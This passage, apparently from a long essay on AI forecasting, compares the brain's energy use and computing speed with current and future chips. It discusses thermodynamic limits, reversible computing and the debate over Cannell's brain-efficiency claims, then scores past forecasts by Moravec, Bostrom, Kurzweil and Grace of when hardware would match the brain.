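The arithmetic is fine, so the argument depends on the 10 terawatts. In his reply, *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg worked back from them to a speed for the brain, using an average of 25 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per operation for the world's computers:

10¹³ watts / (2.5 × 10⁻⁸ joules) = 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

Sandberg points out that this is higher than most estimates, and he offers a check that doesn't depend on knowing the brain's speed. Graphics chips could already transcribe speech fairly well on a few hundred watts or less. On Krauss's figures, such a chip would equal about 10⁻¹¹ of a brain, or roughly one neuron, and transcribing speech surely takes more of a brain than that.

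The average computer is also a poor basis for comparison, because many of the machines in use were old and none was built for this job. Nvidia's Titan X, a graphics chip that anyone could buy in 2015, the year Krauss wrote, did 6.2 × 10¹² operations per second on 250 watts, or 0.04 nanojoules per operation. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, enough Titan X chips to match it would have drawn about 40 kilowatts. Krauss's figure is 250 million times higher.

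Sandberg also objects to Krauss's three-year doubling time for energy efficiency. He cites Koomey's law, the finding that the energy needed per operation halved every 1.57 years, which would cut Krauss's estimate from 120 years to 63. Krauss, who was writing about the previous decade, was closer. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, report that the fast rate held from 1946 to 2000 and that efficiency has since doubled only about every 2.7 years.

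The same calculation gives a very different result for a chip from 2026. Nvidia's Rubin draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts. It should perform about 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, if its 16-bit speed is about twice its speed in the more precise TF32 format, as on earlier Nvidia chips. That is about 2 × 10¹² operations per joule.

| Assumed speed of the brain (operations per second) | Power needed on Rubin chips | Multiple of 20 watts |
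|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith's low end) | 5 watts | 0.25 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 500 watts | 25 |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith's high end) | 50 kilowatts | 2,500 |
| 4 × 10²⁰ (implied by Krauss) | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 500 megawatts | 25 million |

Even at the speed Krauss's figure implies, the machine would now need 200 megawatts, about as much as a large data centre. Most of the drop from 10 terawatts comes from replacing the average computer with a suitable chip, since the Titan X would already have reduced the power to 16 gigawatts. Newer chips are about 80 times as energy-efficient as the Titan X, partly because they use 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones.

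These are the manufacturer's maximum speeds, and real programs fall short of them. At a third of the maximum, which is about what DeepSeek achieved in training its V3 model, the power needed rises from 500 watts to 1,500. So for someone who accepts the 10¹⁵ estimate, the gap in efficiency is now a factor of 25 to 75 rather than a trillion. Closing a gap of 25 requires between four and five doublings of efficiency. That would take about nine years at the recent rate for leading chips, but nearly 40 years at the rate at which 16-bit efficiency improved between Nvidia's H100 and GB300.

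Arithmetic is only part of the bill. Ho and colleagues put the cost of reading one bit from a chip's main memory at about 5 picojoules. Reading one byte for each of 10¹⁴ arriving spikes per second would therefore take

10¹⁴ × 8 × (5 × 10⁻¹² joules) = 4,000 watts,

or eight times the power of the arithmetic. The brain avoids most of this cost because its synapses store the weights in the same place where they use them. A computer can share the cost among many copies of one network, as chatbot companies do when they serve many users at once, but that does nothing for someone who wants a single copy.

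### The Landauer limit for a twenty-watt brain

The Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing a bit can release, is far below the energy that any chip uses. It follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Resetting a memory cell to 0, whether it held a 0 or a 1, turns two possible states of the cell into one. Under the second law, the number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings together can't shrink, so the number for the surroundings must at least double. Their entropy therefore rises by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 of heat.

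Dividing the brain's 20 watts by the limit at body temperature, 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, gives about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Sandberg's essay gives 1.6 × 10²² because it uses 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for the limit, the value you get by using the base-ten logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm. The error is in both his original blog post and the later paper, and it makes the ceiling a little over twice what it should be.

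The ceiling applies to erasures, and the number of erasures per useful operation varies. Adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only an 8-bit result erases eight bits, so 20 watts could power at most 8 × 10²⁰ such additions per second. An ordinary floating-point circuit also discards many intermediate results, which lowers the ceiling further. An operation whose inputs can be recovered from its outputs erases nothing, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

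An upper limit is also a poor guide to how much the brain actually computes. In a conversation with Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan said that such limits help counter the view that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes. But notes of the same conversation compare the method to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

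How close the brain comes to the limit depends on what you count as its computation, and two calculations in Sandberg's essay give very different answers. The first treats each synapse as a compartment governed by the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s to simulate. For 10¹¹ neurons with 8,000 synapses each, the corrected ceiling allows about 8 million erasures per second per synapse. The brain is extremely efficient by this standard, because a perfect computer running the simulation would use more energy than the brain if it erased more than about seven bits per operation.

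The second calculation estimates how fast a network of neurons loses information about its past. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf found that a network of simple model neurons lost about one bit per neuron per spike. At one spike per second, 10¹¹ neurons lose 10¹¹ bits per second, and erasing those bits at the Landauer limit would take 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. By this standard, the brain uses nearly 10¹¹ times as much energy as it needs.

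Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the brain with a machine that has to reproduce its ion channels, and the second with one that only has to produce its spikes. Nobody knows which is closer to what thinking requires. Sandberg points out that the choice of model matters a lot even for a single neuron, since Izhikevich's simplified neuron takes 13 FLOP per millisecond and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations take 1,200.

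The same problem affects claims about the energy the brain uses per operation. A common comparison credits the brain with 10¹⁸ operations per second on 20 watts and adds that each one costs less than an attojoule (10⁻¹⁸ joules). These figures don't fit together:

20 watts / 10¹⁸ per second = 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 20 attojoules.

The brain would have to perform more than 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second to use less than one attojoule on each. Even the figure of 20 attojoules, which assumes 10¹⁸ operations per second, is an artefact of counting. The physicist Karlheinz Meier put the energy of one synaptic transmission at about 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 10,000 attojoules. The figure of 20 is so much lower mainly because it counts an operation for each synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, it uses 20,000 attojoules on each, and an H100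 uses about 35 times as much. If the brain performs 10¹⁸, the H100 uses about 35,000 times as much energy per operation as the brain.

### Reversible computing

A computer could get below the Landauer limit by not erasing any information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns one, so from an output of 0 you can't tell which of three possible inputs went in. A reversible gate returns as many bits as it receives and never maps two inputs to the same output. One such gate takes a and b and returns a and a second bit, which is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match, so you can work out b from the output.

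A long computation built from such gates fills its memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would use as much energy as before. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed how to avoid this. The machine computes the answer, copies it to a separate part of memory, and then runs the whole computation backwards, which returns the rest of the memory to its starting state and leaves only the answer to erase.

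The circuits must also stop wasting the energy they use to represent bits. When a chip connects a wire of capacitance C straight to a supply at voltage V, charging it turns ½CV² into heat, whatever the wire's resistance R. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time t much longer than RC, the loss is only about

(RC/t) × CV².

A reversible circuit that takes ten times as long wastes a tenth as much energy per operation, and in principle the waste can be brought as close to zero as you like. But you need ten times as many circuits to do the same work per second, in addition to the extra steps for running backwards. This isn't worthwhile while chips cost far more than the electricity they use.

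It is unclear whether logically reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, will ever be a good option. David Wolpert told Open Philanthropy in 2020 that physicists who work on the thermodynamics of computing mostly ignore it because they consider it a non-starter. Sandberg notes that correcting errors in a reversible machine also uses energy. A few engineers disagree that the idea is a non-starter, including Michael Frank, who spent decades on it at universities and Sandia National Laboratories before joining Vaire Computing, a start-up that wants to sell reversible chips. For the next decade or so, it seems safer to assume that chips will keep erasing bits.

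### How much better can ordinary chips get?

Ho and colleagues estimate the best efficiency that current types of chips could reach. They look at chips that do 4-bit arithmetic, since fewer bits need less energy, and split the energy of one operation into two parts.

The first part is switching transistors:

E(transistors) = Q × N,

where Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches and N is the number that switch per operation. For Q they start from the Landauer limit and allow one or two more orders of magnitude for reliability, because a switch that barely exceeds the thermal noise makes constant errors. This gives 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. For N they start from a minimal 4-bit multiplier, which takes about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time. The lowest value is therefore 30. Real chips also need circuits to control the arithmetic, so the highest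 value is 3,000.

The second part is charging the wires:

E(wires) = c × L × N × V²,

where c is the capacitance per metre, L is the average length of a wire and V is the supply voltage, with one wire charged for each transistor that switches. Capacitance per metre has hardly changed in 15 years, and they allow for a tenfold improvement at best. Wires could shrink from around 240 nanometres per transistor to somewhere between 190 and 12.5. The voltage could fall from about 0.7 to between 0.6 and 0.1. Theory permits 0.036 volts, but at that level a transistor that is on carries only about four times as much current as one that is off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the gain.

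They also found that leakage hardly matters. If an H100's 80 billion transistors were of an older type, they would leak about 520 watts. The finned transistors that chipmakers adopted in the 2010s reduce this to about a hundredth of a watt.

In the middle of these ranges, transistors and wires each take about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and got a typical ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They assume energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule. An H100 does 1.4 × 10¹² sixteen-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, or a little under eight doublings.

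The estimated ceiling has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. Its authors call their work a first pass. Rubin's specifications imply between 1.5 and 1.9 × 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule in training, about 240 to 310 times below the ceiling. That gap is larger than the H100's factor of 207, although Rubin is newer, because each halving of the number of bits has roughly doubled efficiency on real chips instead of quadrupling it.

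At that ceiling, a 20-watt chip would perform

20 × (2.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵

sixteen-bit operations per second, or 9 × 10¹⁶ with four bits. So ordinary chips could probably reach equal efficiency if the brain's work comes to 10¹⁵ operations per second. They would just about manage it at 10¹⁷, with four-bit numbers and some luck. At 10²¹ they have no chance, and a perfect machine that erased ten bits per operation would fail too.

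The ceiling is also optimistic because Ho and colleagues treat the wires inside the arithmetic circuit as typical of the whole chip, which leaves out the much longer trip to main memory. A program that keeps fetching weights from main memory would hit its limit sooner. However, the ceiling applies only to ordinary chips, which they define to exclude reversible logic, analogue circuits, optical connections and designs that compute inside the memory. If ordinary chips stop improving at the ceiling, engineers will have a strong reason to try these alternatives.

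### Cannell's claim that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell, whose *Brain efficiency* essay is the source of the estimate of a kilowatt per mind, believes that the brain has already got most of what physics has to offer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had put the brain about a million times short of the thermodynamic limit. Cannell thinks this ignores what a synapse does and what wires cost. His argument has three main steps:

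1. A switch at the Landauer limit, around 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, is useless because noise flips it about half the time. Errors become rare enough for a computer at around 1 electronvolt, some 50 times more.
2. A synapse does more than switch. It multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight, to a precision of perhaps eight bits in the better synapses. Doing this with a noisy flow of charged particles takes around 100,000 of them, because each extra bit of precision requires four times as many. The total is about 6,000 electronvolts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules.
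3. A wire is a chain of tiny devices about a nanometre long, each of which has to pass the bit on and pays the energy of a switch to do so. Over the brain's whole wiring, this comes to about a watt.

At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second, the second step adds between 0.1 and 1 watt. The brain's 10 or 20 watts would then be within about a factor of ten of the minimum for any such device. If so, a machine that matches the brain will have little room to improve on the brain's energy use, and will have to be built rather like a brain.

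In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was impressed by the essay but couldn't check the physics himself, posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The post received more than a hundred comments, including several objections to the word "limit".

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier but argues that this energy need not become heat. A machine can recover most of it when erasing the bit, and only kT ln 2 must be lost as heat. The minimum energy lost in a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers is then below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of 6,000. Moving a bit has no minimum energy loss, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without dissipating energy. Cannell replied that he meant conventional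 computers, which discard the energy of each bit, and agreed that he should say so.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist, argued that the claim about wires fails even for conventional ones. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, he explains that a transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal on a wire would stand out clearly from the noise at about 0.7. Chips use the higher voltage for both because it is simpler. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so this wastes a factor of

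(500 / 0.7)² ≈ 500,000.

To save that energy, engineers would need billions of microscopic converters to raise the voltage at each transistor, or a new kind of switch that works at a millivolt. Byrnes describes several candidates, including tiny mechanical switches. He thinks the physics behind some of them is sound, but he doesn't expect any of them to reach a factory soon.

The neatest objection to Cannell's limit came from a commenter, spxtr, who calculated the energy lost in 100 metres of thick coaxial cable. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the estimate for conventional chips, had suggested a similar test with an Ethernet cable, though he doubted that it would beat the limit. If one watt of signal at 5 gigahertz enters the coaxial cable, 0.906 watts turn to heat along the way, and the remaining signal can still carry about 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore about 0.05 femtojoules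 (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, while Cannell's theoretical minimum was around 10. This shows that his minimum is not a law of nature, but a coaxial cable is too large to connect transistors on a chip, and the example doesn't show that a wire on a chip could do as well.

In the discussion of the prize, one commenter asked how a synapse could be anywhere near a thermodynamic limit when each spike releases some 10,000 molecules, which the cell must then pump back along with thousands of ions. Cannell replied that a synapse stores a weight, multiplies by it, adjusts it through learning and amplifies the result, and that doing all this at eight bits of precision takes about that many particles. He agreed that a synapse would be hugely wasteful if it needed to do only a single yes-or-no operation.

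The most damaging objection seems to be that modeling what a synapse does may take far more energy than reproducing what it contributes to thinking. Even if every step of Cannell's argument were right, he would have shown only that nobody can imitate a brain synapse by synapse on much less than 10 watts. A program that reaches the same conclusions by other means might not need 10¹⁴ multiplications per second.

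Gietelink Oldenziel divided the prize among Byrnes, Erdil, DaemonicSigil and spxtr. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he wrote that he had become much more sceptical and that Cannell's model of wires as chains of nanometre devices was probably invalid. He still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible.

Cannell's argument seems to fail as a claim about physics, but as a rough claim about the machines people know how to make, it holds up better than one would guess from the prize. At the maximum efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate for conventional chips, without using Cannell's model of wires, 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 3.4 watts with 16-bit numbers and 0.2 watts with 4-bit ones. The brain's 20 watts are 6 to 100 times that minimum. These ratios assume that thinking takes 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 10¹³ are enough,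 the brain uses 600 to 10,000 times the minimum.

### What equal efficiency is worth

For many purposes it makes little difference whether a machine matches the brain's efficiency. Suppose a machine has a person's abilities but uses 1,000 times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry paid in 2023, its electricity costs

20 × $0.10 = $2 per hour.

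In the prize discussion, Byrnes compared the machine's electricity cost with human wages to explain why he didn't much care who was right about wires. The machine could use 3,600 times the brain's power before its electricity cost as much as a worker on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and some 15,000 times before it cost as much as a worker on $30 an hour. But at Krauss's 10 terawatts, the electricity would cost a billion dollars an hour.

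The chips cost more than the electricity. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023, while running it at full power for five years would cost around $3,000. A 20-kilowatt machine would contain about 29 H100s. Spread over five years of continuous use, they would cost about $20 per hour, well above the minimum wage. The price of hardware would therefore make such a machine uneconomic for low-paid work long before the price of electricity did. If chips become much cheaper, electricity will make up more of the total, and the limit on energy efficiency will then set a minimum cost for computing.

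Efficiency matters much more when the machine has to carry its own power supply. A humanoid robot's battery holds about two kilowatt-hours. A 20-kilowatt computer would empty it in six minutes, and a 500-watt one would empty it in four hours even if the motors used no power. A person's brain and body together run on about 100 watts. Cannell thinks this energy limit is partly why robotics lags behind other kinds of AI. A robot can send its harder problems to a data centre by radio, but it has to compute fast reactions, such as keeping its balance, on board.

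The total supply of electricity also limits how many machines can run. All eight billion human brains together use about 160 gigawatts, less than 5% of the world's average electricity generation of roughly 3.5 terawatts. All of that generation could run about 175 million machines that use 20 kilowatts each. The 60 gigawatts of data centres that SemiAnalysis counts as under construction could run three million of them, or 120 million if each used 500 watts. That 40-fold gain in efficiency would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to replace a country's workforce, even though the owner of one machine would hardly notice it.

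## When hardware was forecast to match the brain, and how the forecasts did

A forecast of this kind needs a speed for the brain, a budget, and a trend in how much speed a dollar buys. If the budget buys a speed S today, the brain's speed is C, and speed per dollar doubles every D years, then

years to wait = D × log₂(C / S).

In 2026 about $2,000 buys 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, going by the list price of a large graphics card. From that starting point the crossing dates are:

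| Assumed speed of the brain | Doubling every two years | Doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 2033 | 2043 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2053 | 2092 |

A thousandfold increase in the brain figure delays the date by 20 years on the faster trend and about 50 on the slower one. The budget matters just as much, because spending $2 million buys a thousand times the speed at the start and so moves the second row's dates forward to match the first row's. Two forecasters who agree about brains and chips can still be decades apart if one has a household appliance in mind and the other a research project.

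### The forecasts and their budgets

Moravec based his forecast on a budget of $1,000. The best experimental supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his figure for the brain, 100 million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He saw no reason to use such a machine to create one artificial human when real people were plentiful and inexpensive. He thought AI would have to wait until brain-level computing power was affordable, and he expected home computers to reach that level before 2030.

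His date didn't require computers to keep doubling in speed every year, as they did in the late 1990s. He put the computers available to AI programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS, so they had to become 200,000 times faster to match his estimate for the brain, which takes between 17 and 18 doublings. They would have got there around 2016 by doubling every year, or in 2024 by doubling every 18 months.

Ten years later Moravec was less optimistic. In *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008; online 2009), he wrote that a typical home computer did about 10,000 MIPS and was still at least 10,000 times too weak to match the brain. He expected closing that gap to take another 20 or 30 years, which moved the date to between 2028 and 2038, and he predicted a freely moving robot with human intellect by 2040.

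The philosopher Nick Bostrom based his forecasts on the world's fastest supercomputer, regardless of price. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as a lower estimate for the brain and 10¹⁷ as an upper one. The fastest machine in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹². Assuming that speed doubled every 12 or 18 months, Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines. His later *When Machines Outsmart Humans* assumed a more cautious doubling time of two years and expected supercomputers to reach the upper figure before 2019.

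In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010 and personal computers to reach it around 2020, though a list in the same essay gives 2023 for $1,000 of hardware. He expected intelligence to come later. A list of his predictions in *Computerwoche* gives 2025 for computers simulating an entire human brain and 2030 for machines matching human intelligence "in range and subtlety".

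He also assumed that the trend would speed up. By his account, speed per dollar doubled every three years in the early twentieth century, every two in the middle and every year by 2001. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, turns this into a formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

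Kurzweil's formula assumes that computing speed rises in proportion to knowledge, that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing speed multiplied by spending on computers, and that spending grows exponentially. It gives 10¹⁶ in 2023 and 10¹⁹, his figure for simulating neurons in detail, about eight and a half years later. That is why he could say that being wrong about the brain by orders of magnitude hardly matters. With a steady two-year doubling, the same thousandfold error would shift the date by 20 years.

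In 2015 Grace estimated for AI Impacts that using one FLOP/s of hardware for an hour cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars. At that price, hardware matching Moravec's estimate for the brain cost about $3 an hour, and hardware matching Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s cost $1,000. Emulating a brain at three levels of detail from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which needed 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, would have cost $100,000, a billion dollars and a trillion dollars an hour. If prices fell tenfold every four years, the three emulations would cost the same as a person paid $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 and 2055.

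Grace also questioned Moravec's budget. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, far less than any worker it might replace. She thought somebody would build a human-level AI by the time the hardware cost $1 million. On her trend, the hardware reaches that price more than a decade before it reaches $1,000. Moravec's budget makes more sense for a robot that millions of people might buy.

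### Scoring them with the machines of 2026

| Machine | Price | Speed, FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card | $1,999 at launch in 2025 | 10¹⁴ (32-bit), 1.7 × 10¹⁵ (4-bit) | 32 gigabytes |
| Nvidia Rubin, a data-centre chip | About $70,000 to $110,000, as a share of a rack | 4 × 10¹⁵ (16-bit), 3.5 × 10¹⁶ (4-bit) | 288 gigabytes |
| El Capitan, a supercomputer in California | About $600 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ (64-bit), 4 × 10¹⁹ (16-bit) | 5,400 terabytes |

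The RTX 5090 is a fair test of a $1,000 budget from around 1998, because US consumer prices have roughly doubled since then, though many shops have charged $3,000 or more for the card. El Capitan led the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers at the end of 2025, but companies seldom enter their AI machines, some of which are larger. Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, enough for around 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Companies have built bigger machines since.

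On speed, Moravec did very well. His 100 million MIPS converts to roughly 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and in September 2020 Nvidia released a card, the RTX 3080, that did this for $699. The RTX 5090 does more than three times as much. But the conversion between instructions and FLOP/s comes from ordinary computers, and Moravec was counting the instructions of a universal machine that can run any program well. A graphics card is fast only at highly parallel work. An ordinary 16-core processor at 5 gigahertz that completes four instructions per cycle does

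16 × (5 × 10⁹) × 4 = 3.2 × 10¹¹ instructions per second,

or 320,000 MIPS, which is about 300 times too slow. The graphics card seems the better comparison, since brains also do a great many simple things in parallel, but it isn't the machine he was forecasting.

Moravec's memory forecast was far off. He called for 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the 32 gigabytes in an RTX 5090. Buying 100 terabytes of ordinary computer memory would have cost around $300,000 in mid-2025, and a shortage has since raised the price several times over. Hard disks could hold that much for a few thousand dollars, but Moravec expected a computer to be able to read through its whole memory in about a second. A 20-terabyte disk that reads 250 megabytes per second takes 22 hours to read in full.

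The two verdicts differ because Moravec expected memory and speed to grow together. Throughout the history of computing, he wrote, machines had kept about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, because customers who bought too much of one soon bought more of the other. Bostrom relied on the same ratio when he concluded that speed would be the bottleneck and that forecasters could ignore memory. Ordinary desktop computers are still within a factor of ten or so of that ratio. The RTX 5090, however, performs over 3,000 operations per second for each byte of memory, so if Moravec's memory requirement is right, his machine is still a long way off at his price.

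A larger budget solves the problem. About 350 Rubin chips can hold 100 terabytes in their own fast memory. They fill five racks, which cost $25 million to $39 million in total. Two racks are enough if the program can also use the slower memory attached to their ordinary processors. El Capitan has enough memory for 54 brain models of this size. But it could not run Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network, which needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 8,000 terabytes. El Capitan is fast enough but has only two-thirds of the required memory.

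Bostrom's hardware dates were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, and another American supercomputer, Summit, passed 10¹⁷ in June 2018. Over the two decades to 2018, the top speed doubled about every 15 months, between the two rates he had tried. From then to the end of 2025 it doubled only about every 23 months, so a forecast made in 2018 from the earlier trend would have given dates that were too early. He also made what he called a wild guess, which proved wrong, that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them by about 2012.

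Kurzweil's forecasts were less accurate. No supercomputer reached 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s until 2013, three years later than he predicted. His forecast for home computers assumed circuits specialised for neural networks, at least 100 times cheaper per calculation than ordinary ones, so the RTX 5090's four-bit speed is the more generous comparison and probably the fair one. His figure for 2023 is still 12 times that speed, and about 190 times the card's 32-bit speed. For 2026, his formula gives 10¹⁷ calculations per second, which is 60 times the card's four-bit speed and about 1,000 times its 32-bit speed.

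Kurzweil went wrong mainly by extrapolating the acceleration. His formula has speed per dollar doubling every 11 months by 2023, but arithmetic per dollar in AI chips has recently doubled about every 20 months, even with help from smaller number formats. He did expect Moore's law to end by 2019, but he predicted that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over and keep growth accelerating. Nothing has done so yet. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether such trends predict anything or only connect data points that somebody picked. Kurzweil's curve passed through 49 "famous" computers over a century, and its steady exponential growth has held up much better than the predicted acceleration.

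In his 2024 book, Kurzweil uses 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the brain, 1/200 of his 2001 figure. By that figure, the RTX 5090 matches the brain, and his original date would be roughly right. The lower figure may well be the better estimate, but since the forecast comes true because he lowered the estimate, it is little evidence that anyone can predict hardware.

How well Grace's first date, 2027, holds up depends on whether you look at the machine's arithmetic or its memory. The launch price of an RTX 5090, spread over three years of continuous use, comes to 7.6 cents an hour before electricity. Reaching 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic takes about 9,500 cards, or $725 an hour, which is too expensive. With four-bit numbers it takes 600 cards and $45 an hour, which would beat her date if a spiking network can tolerate such low precision. But holding the network's 8,000 terabytes in memory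 would take 250,000 cards, at $19,000 an hour.

Her rate of price decline looks too fast when the precision of the arithmetic is held constant. The RTX 5090 gives about eight and a half times as much 32-bit arithmetic per dollar as the Titan X, which cost $999 ten years earlier. With a tenfold gain every four years, it would have given about 300 times as much.

Grace quotes Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 forecasts of when a $1 million machine could run the spiking network. Extrapolating from supercomputers gave 2019, and extrapolating from ordinary computers gave 2042, so the date depended heavily on the choice of trend. The 2019 forecast was wrong, since a million dollars in 2026 buys 500 RTX 5090s, which together are still about 20 times too slow in 32-bit arithmetic. If price-performance keeps improving about tenfold per decade, $1 million will buy enough speed around 2039, close to the 2042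 forecast.

### Sandberg's simulation, where Moore's law levels off

All these forecasts assume that the trend lasts until it reaches the brain. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, instead let it flatten out, and ran 100,000 imaginary histories to see when whole brain emulation would arrive. In each one the program did the following:

1. It drew a level of detail at random, centred on a model that tracks ion channels and voltages (around 10²² FLOP/s), and looked up the speed required.
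2. It drew a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. It picked data points at random from the historical record of computer performance per dollar, fitted an S-shaped curve to them, and found when the budget would buy the required speed, if it ever would.
4. It picked a start date within 30 years for serious work on scanning a brain, then drew a time for the scanning to succeed (about ten years on average) and a much more uncertain time for neuroscientists to learn how to turn a scan into a working model.
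5. It took the latest of the dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience as the date of the first emulation.

With one set of historical data, compiled by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. But these figures leave out the 20% of runs in which the curve flattened before hardware was good enough, so emulation never arrived. When those runs are included, the chance of emulation by 2064 in the model is 40%, which is half of the remaining 80%.

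Sandberg had earlier used data from the economist William Nordhaus. With those data, hardware never became good enough in 51% of runs, yet the median date was 2059, five years earlier. The dataset that is worse for emulation gives an earlier date because the median excludes runs in which hardware levels off too low. If you count every run, the median outcome with Nordhaus's data is that emulation never happens.

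When Sandberg fitted plain exponential curves, which never flatten, the median date moved later, to 2115. A plain exponential has to fit the whole historical record with one growth rate, so it follows the slow long-run average. An S-curve can follow the faster growth after 2000 and level off later, so it predicts faster progress over the next few decades even though it assumes a limit.

We can learn very little from the historical data about where the ceiling is. For 2100, the first dataset gives a 90% range from about 10⁹ to 3 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS per dollar, which spans 37 orders of magnitude. The top of that range is physically unrealistic, because a dollar would have to buy hundreds of kilograms of computer running at the limit Sandberg cites, about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram of matter. The model's forecast depends mostly on when the slowdown comes, and a curve fitted to earlier years can't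 predict that.

How much a slowdown matters depends on how far away the target is. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, a single Rubin chip is already fast enough, whatever limit future chips reach. Sandberg's typical emulation needs 10²² FLOP/s. His largest budget, $1 billion, buys 500,000 RTX 5090s today, which together do 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and are 200 times too slow. Closing that gap takes between seven and eight doublings, which would last until about 2041 if each takes two years and 2064 if each takes five. If chips stop improving after a hundredfold gain, that budget will never buy enough speed.

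Electricity makes this worse, and the model omits its cost. At Rubin's efficiency, 10²² FLOP/s would draw 5 gigawatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $4.4 billion a year, more than four times the largest budget in the simulation. Sandberg does note that many of the successful runs would use far more power than a brain, and that some would use more than the world then generated.

He warns readers to be very skeptical of the predictions, since they mostly combine his own guesses. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in only 56% of the runs with the first dataset and 32% with the second. In most of the others, neuroscience came last, and by then chips were sometimes so cheap that a million dollars could run billions of emulations at once.

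### A hardware date is not an intelligence date

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, attacked the whole approach in 2000. In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, he wrote that software hardly improves as computers get faster, and called this the "Great Shame" of computer science. One of his laptops took an hour to index its files. Ten years later, a laptop that was far better in every respect had to run overnight to do the same job, because he had more files and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks.

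More generally, he argued in the Edge essay that doubling a problem's size usually more than doubles the work. Large programs are also brittle and break where something natural would bend, and programmers in a hurry pile new code on top of old. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these difficulties "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and he doubted that anyone knew enough to compare brains with computers.

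In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said that people broadly accept the hardware forecast, but that whether the software will exist is more controversial. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, he agreed that enough hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and gave three reasons to expect the software anyway.

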